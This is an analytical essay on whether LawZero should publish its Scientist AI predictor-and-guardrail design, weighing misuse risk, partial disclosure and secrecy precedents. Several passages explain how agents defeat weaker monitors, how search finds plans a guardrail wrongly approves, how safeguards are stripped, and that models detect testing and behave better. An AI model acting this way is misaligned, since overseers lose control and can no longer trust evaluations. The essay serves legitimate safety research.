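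Publication also lets others find what a design lacks. *AI Safety* (2026) builds on the published requirements by placing the Predictor in a larger scheme with independent verification and operational controls. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would forecast the likely consequences, and the rest of the scheme would provide separate checks before and after installation.

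François, Péran and colleagues (2025) make the wider case for openness in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, which reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University hosted in San Francisco in November 2024. They conclude that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny, letting many groups develop their own protections, and bringing a range of cultures into the oversight of AI. One of their examples is Gemma Scope, a public set of tools for finding interpretable features inside a language model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which the research organisation FAR.AI lists among Bengio's publications, adds that a science of safe open models needs open research methods and evaluations as well as open weights.

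This kind of scrutiny mostly requires something people can run. A reader of a design can find a mistake in a proof but can't measure how often the finished system underestimates harm. Releasing more therefore strengthens the argument from scrutiny, but it also increases the danger.

Publishing designs might also limit the concentration of power. Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship is probably even more likely than an accidental loss of control. If one company or government had the only design for a safe and very capable AI, everyone else would have to either depend on that owner or build something more dangerous. Publication would give countries without a leading AI company a design to start from.

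Bengio shares this concern but doesn't conclude that LawZero should publish everything. He prefers a coalition of countries that would develop AI together and agree not to use it to dominate others. He suggested that safer technology would give these countries "a card to trade" in negotiations. They would have much less bargaining power if everybody already had the design. In January, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused for political reasons "in the wrong hands", and that LawZero's board would help decide how to share the work and with whom.

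The argument from adoption is also in tension with the claim that the design adds little. Companies are most likely to adopt the design if it predicts better than what they have now, but a better predictor would also help anyone building an agent, including those who would leave out the guardrail. The design could still attract careful companies and be of little use to careless ones if its main appeal were trustworthiness, for instance to a bank that wouldn't otherwise risk using an agent.

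### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe propose comparing these effects by asking how much a piece of knowledge helps people who would cause harm and how much it helps people trying to prevent it. They leave out other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, and mainly consider deliberate misuse. In an appendix, they suggest that the same reasoning could apply to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. Assessing a passive design requires both versions, because its main purpose is to prevent accidents and one of the main worries about it is that someone will deliberately convert it into an agent.

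On the attackers' side, they first consider "counterfactual possession", which is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or obtaining it from each other. The techniques that Bengio and colleagues suggest for training the Predictor are already public, but LawZero itself hasn't finished working out how to combine them on a large scale. A small criminal group is unlikely to work it out first. If LawZero succeeds and publishes the details, such a group would learn something it probably couldn't have discovered on its own.

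Whether attackers could use a published design depends on what Shevlane and Dafoe call absorption and application capacity, which is their ability to understand the research and obtain whatever else they need to apply it. With complete instructions for building a predictor, they would still need an enormous dataset, skilled engineers and a great deal of computation, which counts in favour of publishing.

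Transferability counts against publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe use this term for how easily people can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, as when the design of a detector shows how to evade it. A passive design transfers unusually well because the predictor behind the guardrail can also rate the steps of a harmful plan, as in the bank fraud example.

These factors imply that publication most helps groups in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, which are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it themselves. Where this zone lies depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight mostly helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it. Code mostly helps weaker groups, since strong ones can write their own from the paper, and weights help those who can't afford the training. On this account, publishing only a design for a passive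 AI would mainly help well-resourced newcomers, such as a second-rank AI company or a government laboratory.

Defenders also differ in whether they would have found the knowledge themselves and whether they can apply it. The leading AI companies are best placed to do both because they employ many of the world's best researchers and have the necessary computers. Publication may therefore give them little they couldn't invent. But if Bengio is right that their problem is a lack of attention, they won't invent it, and a convincing publication could matter a lot. Publication would also increase the number of people working on the solution, which Shevlane and Dafoe list as a separate factor. For example, university researchers with no access to LawZero's internal work could contribute.

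The remaining factors are whether an effective defence exists and how hard it is to spread. Both favour publishing software flaws, because a programmer can often write a repair within weeks and an automatic update delivers it to everyone. They weigh against publishing knowledge of nuclear engineering, because the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anybody build a better bunker. Unlike the blueprint, a passive design includes a possible defence, the guardrail. Only a few companies build the most capable agents, so a government could in principle require all of them to install one. But a guardrail requires far more resources than a software update. Wiblin estimated that a company training a second model to monitor its agent would need about twice the computation, and Bengio called that roughly right.

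Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in AI, publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. One reason is that AI can be used to exploit habits that people can't easily change. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can quickly stop people from trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn against applying conclusions from computer security to AI.

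François and colleagues rely on the comparison anyway. They cite the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which says security experts generally think open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often get the tools regardless. But defenders can use an open security tool to scan their own networks no matter who is attacking them, whereas the guardrail in a passive design protects people from an agent only if the agent's operator has connected the guardrail.

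### What the guardrail can protect

If a good guardrail had existed in July 2026, OpenAI could have used it to check each action before an agent carried it out, which might have prevented the incident. Hugging Face could not have used it to stop the attack, because the agents belonged to OpenAI. A guardrail can therefore help a great deal with accidents at a cooperative company, but it can't help the victim of a hostile builder, who has good reason not to install one. In April, Fortune (2026) reported Bengio's warning that users can also strip the safeguards from openly released models.

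A cooperative company may also lack a guardrail capable enough to monitor its agent. At LawZero's launch, Bengio said the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent (Campus Technology, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, 2025). A cleverer agent might find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly considers safe. In 2026, he qualified this, saying that a guardrail may need less computation than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. He still thought that an agent could defeat a monitor less intelligent than itself, though he and Wiblin agreed that an independent and honest monitor might be useful even if it were weaker.

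The condition puts defenders at a disadvantage. A developer that wants protection has to keep its guardrail about as good as its best agent, at least at judging harm, and do so again with each new generation, whereas an attacker needs only an agent good enough to do the damage. If the published design improves both agents and guardrails, the guardrails may only keep pace with the agents.

Bengio's longer-term answer is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. He called the alternative, in which an adversary trains an agent to get past somebody else's guardrail, "hopeless", because every guardrail is imperfect. Joint training might solve the problem for a developer that controls both parts, but it doesn't affect agents that other people build.

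Defenders have other uses for a good predictor. LawZero expects the Scientist AI to speed up research in fields including cybersecurity, so a company like Hugging Face might use one to find its own weaknesses before an attacker does. Shevlane and Dafoe are also more optimistic about defence in software than in any other area. But an attacker with an equally good predictor could search for the same weaknesses, and the outcome would depend on who found them first and how quickly the defenders could repair them.

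### How much added risk would cancel the benefit

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that, over some period, the risk of a catastrophe caused by the leading developers is 10% without publication and the risk of one caused by anybody else is 2%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.90 × 0.98) = 11.8%.

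Now suppose that publication persuades some leading developers to use the safe design, which reduces their risk to 9%, but also helps other builders, whose risk rises to 2.5%. The total becomes

1 − (0.91 × 0.975) ≈ 11.3%.

Publication has reduced the total by about half a percentage point, even though it has increased the risk from other builders by a quarter. The benefit vanishes once their risk reaches q, where

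0.91 × (1 − q) = 0.882,

which gives a q of about 3.1%. In this example, publication is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about 1.1 percentage points to the risk from everybody else.

The result depends heavily on whether the leading developers adopt the design. The risk from them falls only if they do, but other builders can learn from the design either way. If the risk from others rises to 2.5% regardless, the chance of adoption must be at least 46% for publication to reduce the total risk. Bengio's doubts about whether companies will pay attention are therefore a serious problem for the case for publishing.

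The leading developers might also use the better predictor to build more capable agents. If that cancelled the benefit of the guardrail, their risk would stay at 10% and publication would raise the total to about 12.3%. But if the design reduced their risk to 7%, it would remain worth publishing until the risk from others reached about 5.2%, more than two and a half times its original level.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and they would change over time. If a company would have invented a similar guardrail within two years anyway, publication protects it for at most two years, but other builders can keep using the design as computation becomes cheaper.

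## The case for publishing some parts and withholding others

A developer might publish the safety argument and the test results but restrict the training method, the code and the weights. A company can mostly decide whether to adopt a passive design from the argument and the results, while somebody who plans to leave out the guardrail mostly needs to know how to train the predictor.

Whether partial publication is better than full publication depends on how many companies would still adopt the design. In the invented example above, full publication cut the leading developers' risk of causing a catastrophe from 10% to 9% and raised everybody else's from 2% to 2.5%, for a total risk of about 11.3%. Suppose partial publication raises everybody else's risk only to 2.1%. If the leading developers adopt the design just as readily, the total falls to 10.9%. If none of them adopt it, the total is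 11.9%, slightly worse than publishing nothing. With these numbers, partial publication is better than full publication only if it preserves at least 63% of the reduction in the leading developers' risk.

### What makes information dangerous

Nick Bostrom's 2011 paper *Information Hazards* defines the term as risks that come from spreading true information. Some come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, and others from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. The paper also describes attention hazards, in which pointing out that certain facts matter increases a danger, even though the facts were already public.

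Withholding the code and weights of a passive AI reduces the danger from releasing detailed data, but does much less to stop dangerous ideas from spreading or attracting attention. LawZero's researchers published the idea in 2025 and pointed readers to generative flow networks, a public technique that many builders might not have considered. Test results can also spread a dangerous idea. If LawZero showed that a small Scientist AI was as capable as an ordinary model of the same size, every other laboratory would learn that the approach works and is worth copying. But a developer can't simply leave out good results, because they would also persuade companies to adopt the design.

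Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* compares several kinds of openness. He thought openness about safety measures and a developer's goals was plausibly good overall. But openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make the race between developers closer around the time advanced AI arrives. For example, a developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on a safety method and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead probably can't. This is a reason to restrict the training method even if every reader means well.

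### When any one of several people can publish

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described another problem in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, because only one of them has to think the step worthwhile.

Suppose that releasing a training method would do one unit of net harm, and that everyone who has the method estimates its net benefit with an independent error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release to be beneficial. The chance that at least one of n people makes this mistake is

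1 − 0.84^n,

which is about 58% for five people and 82% for ten, even if all of them are careful and well-intentioned.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should consult each other, allow for the possibility that they are the optimistic outlier, or defer to a group decision. A board that decides for all of LawZero would help, but it couldn't bind a university laboratory that had worked out the same method independently. Also, if every member of a board can veto a publication, the most pessimistic member decides, and the board will withhold some material it should have released.

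### MIRI's policy of withholding by default

The Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2018 it adopted a much stricter policy than the middle position. Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that most of MIRI's results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected the release to have a specific safety benefit. MIRI called this research "nondisclosed-by-default".

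MIRI was looking for new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than trained neural networks. Soares, its executive director, thought that success might also make AI more capable, and compared the possible results to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. It limits the damage from rounding errors but doesn't make any calculation faster, so publishing it can't speed up AI. Probability theory isn't enough by itself to recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but he was much less sure that wide distribution would do good if they were like probability theory.

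The Scientist AI's guardrail resembles interval arithmetic, because comparing the probability of harm with and without an answer doesn't make the Predictor more accurate. The method for training the Predictor resembles probability theory, at least if Bengio is right that this training will improve capability.

Several of Soares's other reasons were about the speed of research. MIRI's researchers had noticed they were avoiding ideas that might advance AI capabilities, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew the discussion would stay private. Keeping quiet also saved them the work of explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. These are good reasons for keeping early thoughts private, but they apply less to a nearly finished design.

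Soares expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and show donors that its work was worth funding. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely somebody else was to discover it independently.

In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, cautiously welcomed the group's policy. He thought it was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences of such a step. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

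In its strategy update at the end of 2020, MIRI said that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it was prioritizing policy and public communication. Outsiders never saw most of the technical work, so they can't tell whether more criticism would have exposed its problems sooner or whether secrecy kept anything dangerous from spreading.

### ARIA's restricted machine-learning work

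The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, funded a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check the actions of other AI agents against a mathematical model of the world and a list of safety requirements. ARIA planned to release the tools for writing those models and requirements as open source, but it wanted to restrict the machine-learning part, for which it set aside £18 million.

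Under the plan, one organisation would train AI to build models of the world, reason about them efficiently and estimate whether an action would break a safety requirement. The gatekeeper could then reject actions that were too risky. This is close to a Predictor with a guardrail, and Bengio was the programme's scientific director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (April 2025), a call for proposals, warned that the resulting capabilities would carry substantial misuse risks, and required security good enough to stop those capabilities from spreading "unintentionally and irreversibly".

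ARIA required the organisation to be a nonprofit. It ruled out companies and universities as direct hosts because it didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security, though either could set up a separate nonprofit. The organisation would need a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about its technology served humanity, and a process for reviewing decisions to publish, release weights, grant licences or give access to its systems. A different team in the programme would look for weaknesses in how it made these decisions.

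ARIA had set out even stricter expectations before the call opened. Its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* asked for serious measures against leaks of weights and of "most concrete algorithmic ideas". ARIA preferred trade secrets to patents, which normally require an inventor to publish the invention. Much of the research would not be public by default, although ARIA wanted the organisation to share information with foreign partners when their joint safety depended on it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call of June 2025 let applicants propose their own rules on intellectual property, but still required them to do the technical work in a secure environment.

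These restrictions never had to protect a secret, because ARIA had abandoned the selection by 28 November 2025, after applications closed on 1 October. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director, David Dalrymple, explained that a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because he expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon "by default". Nora Ammann, who later became programme director, confirmed in May 2026 that the £18 million had gone to the open-source tools instead (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). She added that countries had become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers.

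ARIA's experience suggests that the case for secrecy can weaken quickly. Less than eight months after warning that these capabilities could spread irreversibly, ARIA decided that other developers would soon produce many of them anyway. The capabilities could still be dangerous, but ARIA could no longer do much to keep them scarce. The open-source half of the programme carries risk too. Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use the tools to train their next models in formal reasoning, which would make the models more capable as well as easier to check.

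### LawZero's board and Bengio's answer to misuse

LawZero leaves decisions about sharing its work to Bengio and a board with members from outside computer science. According to Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*, the board's chair is Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation. Other members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bengio wants the board to help stop the work from becoming "a tool of domination". LawZero doesn't seem to have published a rule for deciding what to share.

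In the April interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail". He considered this as dangerous as an accidental loss of control.

Bengio's remedy was a treaty that would commit the coalition of countries he favours to building AI safely and sharing its benefits. He thinks researchers could make such a treaty verifiable, even between countries that distrust each other, by changing some of the software or hardware that AI runs on. He expects regulation to be easier once a safe and competitive method exists, but says governments would still need to regulate because some developers would choose the dangerous option.

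Wiblin didn't ask Bengio whether publishing the method would help those developers, but Bengio's plans to release the theory and the contextualization pipeline suggest he is willing to take some of that risk. His treaty also gives LawZero a reason to share the method with certain governments, because countries can't keep a promise to build AI safely unless they know how. They could learn the method under an agreement that kept it from everybody else.

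The three organisations draw their lines in different places:

| Level | MIRI, from 2018 | ARIA's machine-learning work, as planned | LawZero, as of early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Broad themes public, technical details private | Public | Public |
| Safety argument | Private unless release had a specific safety benefit | Release subject to review | Public |
| Training method | Private by default | Protected against leaks | Partly public, with the data pipeline due for release |
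| Code and data | Private by default | Release subject to review | None found |
| Weights | Private by default | Protected against leaks, release subject to review | None found |

LawZero comes closest to the middle position, though it may move away from it when it has more to publish.

### How long a secret lasts

A developer that withholds a method gains time until somebody else discovers it or it leaks, which may happen soon. OpenAI kept the training method for its o1 reasoning model secret, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the model within months.

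The Scientist AI may be fairly easy to rediscover once other laboratories take it seriously. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that some of the theory's requirements may look like "very small changes" to the way developers would train a predictor anyway. Preparing the data may also be fairly easy. Engineers can decide whether to treat a whole database as verified, without judging each statement in it. Wiblin suggested that existing language models could label who said what, when and where, and Bengio replied that this was the plan for an early version.

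However, nobody has yet shown that the method works at scale, and Bengio expected LawZero to need a lot of engineering over the next year or two. The leading companies have the skill to do this work but have so far chosen other priorities. The secret may therefore last until LawZero publishes impressive results, which would give other laboratories a good reason to look for the method.

Leaks are harder to predict. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA language model, and somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. Staff also take what they know to new employers, and even honest researchers can't forget which experiments failed at their last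 job. Meta, for example, recruited researchers from several rivals in 2025.

Ideas are probably harder to protect than weights. Weights are large files, so a developer can store them on a few secure computers and watch for copying. A researcher could explain a small change to a training objective over lunch. LawZero also needs to hire many more researchers and engineers, and each will have to know at least part of the method.

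Keeping a design secret temporarily may still be worthwhile. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and a stricter internal review. The reported aim was to protect its competitive position, so the company evidently thought the delay was worth frustrating some researchers. A similar delay helps safety if careful companies use it to install guardrails or governments use it to pass laws. But if those companies are waiting for the same paper, the delay slows them down too.

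Bengio hopes that an early guardrail will reduce the risk from existing agents while LawZero develops something better. "And that's what we need right now: time," he told Wiblin. Withholding the method delays careless builders, but it also delays careful ones, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### Judging a safety claim without the method

Outsiders can test a finished system without knowing how its developer trained it. They can query it through a website, count its false answers and see whether its guardrail blocks dangerous requests. This might be enough for an ordinary program, but Bengio argues that the most advanced models can detect when somebody is testing them and behave better as a result, which makes good test results less reassuring. A genuine Scientist AI would have no reason to do this because it has no goals, but a tester who sees only a system's answers can't be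 sure that it is a genuine Scientist AI.

The developer also chooses which results to publish. According to the *Financial Times*, Google DeepMind had become more reluctant to share papers that made its Gemini models look worse than rival models. LawZero, as a safety organisation, might be more forthcoming, but it also needs good results to attract money and partners. Readers who see only favourable results can't tell how many unfavourable ones the developer left out.

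Developers could withhold the method from the public but let a few trusted auditors inspect the training code under a confidentiality agreement and publish their verdict. This would work best for companies and governments that already trust the auditors. A rival company or a hostile government may suspect that the auditors missed something or have an interest in the answer, so the verdict would be less useful to them.

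Cryptography might eventually reduce the need for trust. Ammann writes that a proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it, and that they need good reason to believe it concerns the actual system. She suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why, and confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it. In principle, LawZero could use such techniques to prove that it trained its Predictor by an approved procedure while keeping parts of the procedure private. Ammann says that adapting them to systems of the necessary size and kind requires further research.

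### Whether the Scientist AI can be divided in this way

The safety argument for the Scientist AI cannot be published without telling readers what to train the system to do, because the argument is largely a description of that training. The theorem's main conditions are that only the Bayesian posterior minimises the objective and that training ignores the consequences of the Predictor's answers. LawZero also has no secret network architecture to withhold, since a Scientist AI would use the same kinds of network as current models.

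Bengio and colleagues have still managed a partial separation by publishing requirements without a complete procedure for meeting them. Readers can check the proof that any system meeting the requirements has the stated guarantee. An engineer could similarly publish the loads a bridge must withstand, and explain why a bridge that withstands them is safe, without releasing the drawings.

The separation fails when LawZero wants to show that a particular Predictor is safe. To confirm that training ignored the consequences of answers, an auditor would have to see the actual objective, the code that updated the network and the records of how LawZero chose the final version, which together make up most of the training method. LawZero can publish a general safety argument and withhold the method, but it can't prove that the argument applies to its own system without showing somebody the method or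 developing the cryptographic techniques that Ammann describes.

Dividing the design more finely might work better. Several parts seem to do little except make the system safer, including the guardrail's threshold, the searches for dangerous Predictors and the random noise that Bengio says can help secure the guarantee during training. LawZero could publish these in full without giving much help to somebody building an agent. It is harder to decide whether to publish the parts that teach the Predictor to explain its data, because Bengio expects them to make it both more honest and more accurate.

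LawZero could also hold back its research on agents, including Bengio's work on training an agent and its guardrail together. But that wouldn't stop others from building simpler agents, such as the one in the bank fraud example.

The first difficult decision will probably be whether to publish the contextualization pipeline. Outside researchers need one to repeat LawZero's experiments, and careful companies need one to train a Scientist AI. Publishing it could also save a careless builder a great deal of work. But if existing language models can do most of the labelling, that builder could make a rough version without LawZero's help, and withholding the pipeline would mainly inconvenience the researchers and careful companies LawZero wants to reach.

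## How much work separates a passive predictor from an agent

The bank fraud example relied on the assumption that a few lines of ordinary code could turn a predictor into an agent. In theory that is right, because the rule for choosing actions from predictions fits on one line. Following the rule well takes more work, because somebody has to supply sensible actions to choose between and enough computation to compare them. A search through many plans also tends to find plans that look good only because the predictor is wrong about them. If these problems are easy to solve, then premise 1 of the argument against publication is true, and understanding the world is most of the difficulty of building an agent.

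### Choosing actions from predictions

Let P(o | h, a) be the predictor's probability that outcome o will follow if the agent takes action a after the history h. The builder adds a utility, U(o), which is a number that scores how desirable each outcome is. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility,

Σ P(o | h, a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The rule in the bank fraud example is the special case in which U is one if the fraud succeeds and zero if it fails.

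The builder can change the agent's behaviour by changing only the scoring function U. Suppose sending a forged invoice has a 20% chance of stealing $100,000 and making a phone call has a 5% chance of stealing $1 million. If every successful theft scores one, the agent sends the invoice. If the score is the amount stolen, the invoice is worth $20,000 on average and the call $50,000, so the agent makes the call. The predictor gives the same probabilities in both cases.

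Scientist AI's designers intend to use a mild version of this rule. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed using its probabilities to design experiments, so that science wouldn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning. The usual method scores each possible experiment by how much its result should reduce the scientists' uncertainty, then picks the one with the highest score. Code that scored experiments by their military value would be almost identical.

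AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, applies the rule to the most general predictor Hutter could define. This predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the agent's observations so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. At step t, AIXI takes the action a_t that achieves the outermost maximum in

max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m).

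Here ξ is the predictor, m is the final step, and e_k is what the agent observes at step k, including a reward r_k. The formula alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over what might happen next. Removing the maxima and the rewards leaves only ξ, a passive predictor.

No computer can run AIXI, because its predictor considers infinitely many programs. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a practical approximation that used a much simpler predictor and sampled possible futures instead of considering them all. It learned several small games without being given the rules, including noughts and crosses and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. So the recipe works, at least where a simple predictor is good enough.

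AIXI also leaves out some problems that a real agent has. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as standing outside its environment. A real agent runs on a computer that somebody can alter or switch off, and its model of the world has to fit inside that computer. The agent also has to reason about its own parts, which may work against each other. These problems make it hard to prove that an agent will reason well. But companies have built useful agents without solving them, so the problems probably wouldn't stop a builder who doesn't need a proof.

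### The cost of searching for a plan

Looking several steps ahead can take a lot of computation. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, an agent has a million sequences to compare. If the predictor took one second to rate each sequence (an invented speed), rating them all would take about eleven and a half days. If the world could also respond to each action in three ways, there would be 30^6 (729 million) branches, and rating them would take about 23 years.

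A builder can avoid most of this work. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent doesn't need the best plan, since several are usually good enough. They also note that a trained network can propose a chess move instantly, whereas other programs search a tree of possible moves. With three promising actions proposed at each step instead of ten arbitrary ones, only 729 sequences would remain, which would take about twelve minutes at the same speed.

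The code in the bank fraud example needs even fewer queries because it looks only one step ahead. With ten options at each of six steps, it makes 60 queries. However, this leaves the hard part to the predictor. The chance that a phone call leads to a successful fraud depends on what the group does next, so the predictor has to predict the group's later decisions. If it predicts that the group will act clumsily, it may give a low rating to a first step that a competent group could exploit.

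Errors are probably a bigger obstacle than cost, because searching through many plans requires a far more accurate predictor than judging a short list. Suppose that 100 plans in a million would work, and that the predictor gives a high rating to all of them, but also to one in every thousand useless plans. The search then returns about 1,100 highly rated plans, of which only about 9% would work. If an expert instead proposed ten plans, five of which would work, the same predictor would probably identify those five correctly.

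This counts against premise 1, because a predictor that answers ordinary questions well could still make a poor agent. The agent can try a plan, see it fail and try another, but this works only where failure has few consequences. A group looking for a fault in its own copy of a program can fail thousands of times, while a group phoning a bank may get only a few attempts before the staff become suspicious.

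### Safety features that help a planner

Some of the features that would make the Scientist AI safer would also reduce these problems for somebody building an agent.

An agent needs to know what its actions would cause, not just what usually accompanies them. For example, hospital records may show that patients who receive a powerful drug die more often, only because doctors give it to the sickest people. An agent that relied on this correlation would avoid a drug that works. Bengio and colleagues (2026) want the Predictor to answer questions about interventions, because the guardrail has to compare what would happen if the system released an answer with what would happen if it didn't. They also require training to give a minimum weight to intervention questions about harm.

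A builder could similarly ask the Predictor whether an action would achieve a goal. Nobody has tested whether a Predictor trained mainly on questions about harm would predict equally well whether a fraud will succeed. But the two questions are closely related, since a good estimate of whether a fraud will harm a bank is also a good estimate of whether it will work.

The Predictor's estimates of its own reliability are similarly useful to an agent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Scientist AI could report a confidence interval with each probability, so that it could reject questions it couldn't answer reliably. In the example with a million plans, an agent could use those intervals to discard many of the useless plans with high ratings.

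### What the designers expect

The Scientist AI's designers knew from the start that a feedback loop would turn it into an agent. The 2025 paper's measures against agency include ruling out persistent recurrence, internal or external, which means the system should not carry information from one question to the next. The Predictor in the 2026 design has no memory of earlier questions. However, the scaffold, which is the code around the network, may include a history of past queries in a new one, so the restriction applies only to the network. Someone who wanted an agent could write their own code to keep that history.

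According to the 2026 paper's abstract, its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". Bengio now wants to build such a system himself. He told 80,000 Hours that his earlier presentations had focused on safe oracles and could have been clearer, since the world is demanding agents. After the guardrail, the next step in LawZero's research is an agentic Scientist AI. It would start from questions about the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and with an honest predictor, Bengio said, "you can actually just produce a policy out of it".

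Wiblin said people had once criticised the plan because it seemed too easy to turn the oracle into an agent. Bengio agreed that his agent would work basically as the critics described, and said the important thing was to prevent the policy from exploiting the guardrail's errors.

An agent that searches through enough actions can find the guardrail's errors, just as the search in the example of the million plans found the predictor's. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in ten thousand, an agent that proposes ten harmful actions has about a 0.1% chance of getting one approved. An agent that searches through a million harmful actions will find about a hundred that the guardrail would approve. Bengio's plan to train the policy and the guardrail together is meant to keep the policy away from situations where the guardrail is uncertain.

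Bengio claims that this agent would have the same kind of guarantee as the Predictor. The probability that it achieved a "challenging and harmful" goal of its own accord would be exponentially small, where a "challenging" goal is one that a randomly initialised network could reach only by extraordinary luck. "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" he asked. But the claim about agents is much less well supported, because the theorem published in July covers only the Predictor and the paper leaves safety cases for agents to future work.

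One commenter on Wiblin's summary of the interview also didn't see how a system based only on prediction could match one trained directly by reinforcement learning on tasks that require action. Bengio expects the agentic version to need about as much computation as the leading models. Someone may be able to turn a predictor into some kind of agent in an afternoon, but making that agent competitive with the best could take a large research programme.

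### What the guarantees cover without a guardrail

In the safety theorem, a Predictor is dangerous if it adds too much risk while its guardrail is in place. One could redefine danger for a system without a guardrail and repeat the proof, but the result would be useless.

If somebody removed the guardrail and connected the Predictor to code that pursues a harmful goal, even a perfect Predictor would add to the risk, because the code could use its accurate forecasts. Nearly perfect Predictors would add almost as much. In a narrow enough band at the lowest level of loss, practically every Predictor would be dangerous, so R_shell, the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, would be close to one. C_bad, the factor by which training may increase that share, is at least one, because the bound must also hold before training begins. The theorem's upper limit on the probability of a dangerous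 Predictor would therefore be close to one or higher, which guarantees almost nothing, since no probability exceeds one.

The argument that the Predictor is accurate still holds without the guardrail. Most of the reason to think that it has no hidden goals also holds, as long as the builder trains it in the prescribed way. Unfortunately, these properties mainly benefit the builder. A criminal group could rely on the Predictor's forecasts without worrying that it was secretly working against them.

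The group could still lose control of the agent by giving it a badly chosen goal. For example, code that scores only the balance of one bank account would give a high score to a plan that emptied the owner's other accounts into it. The Predictor could correctly forecast that the owner would be furious, but the code would not request that forecast.

A builder might also keep the guardrail and change what it prevents. Bengio and colleagues let the system's designers define the harmful event, H, and their theorem applies to any choice of H. An army could define H as the loss of its own soldiers and have no guardrail against killing anybody else, which would make the agent safer for the army but more dangerous for its enemies.

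### Language models that became agents

Language models are the closest thing to a real test of converting a passive predictor into an agent, because developers first train them to predict text and then turn them into agents. ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google described in 2022, is one of the clearest early examples. Its main experiments used PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model that Google had trained only to predict text.

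Without changing PaLM's weights, Yao and colleagues gave it one or two worked examples in which a short written thought came before an action and the action's result came after. PaLM then continued the pattern for a new task. Ordinary code carried out each action PaLM wrote and added the result to the text, and PaLM continued from there.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as finding an object and cleaning it, the best version of ReAct completed 71% of tasks. An earlier system trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type of task completed 37%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time. A system trained with human demonstrations and reinforcement learning did so about 29% of the time, and human experts did so about 60% of the time.

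These results support premise 1, since training PaLM took an enormous amount of computation and the rest took only a short program and some examples. The quality of the predictor also mattered a lot. When the researchers tried ReAct on smaller versions of PaLM for answering questions with the help of Wikipedia, it did worse than simpler ways of prompting the same models. After they trained these models further on 3,000 examples, ReAct did better than all the simpler methods.

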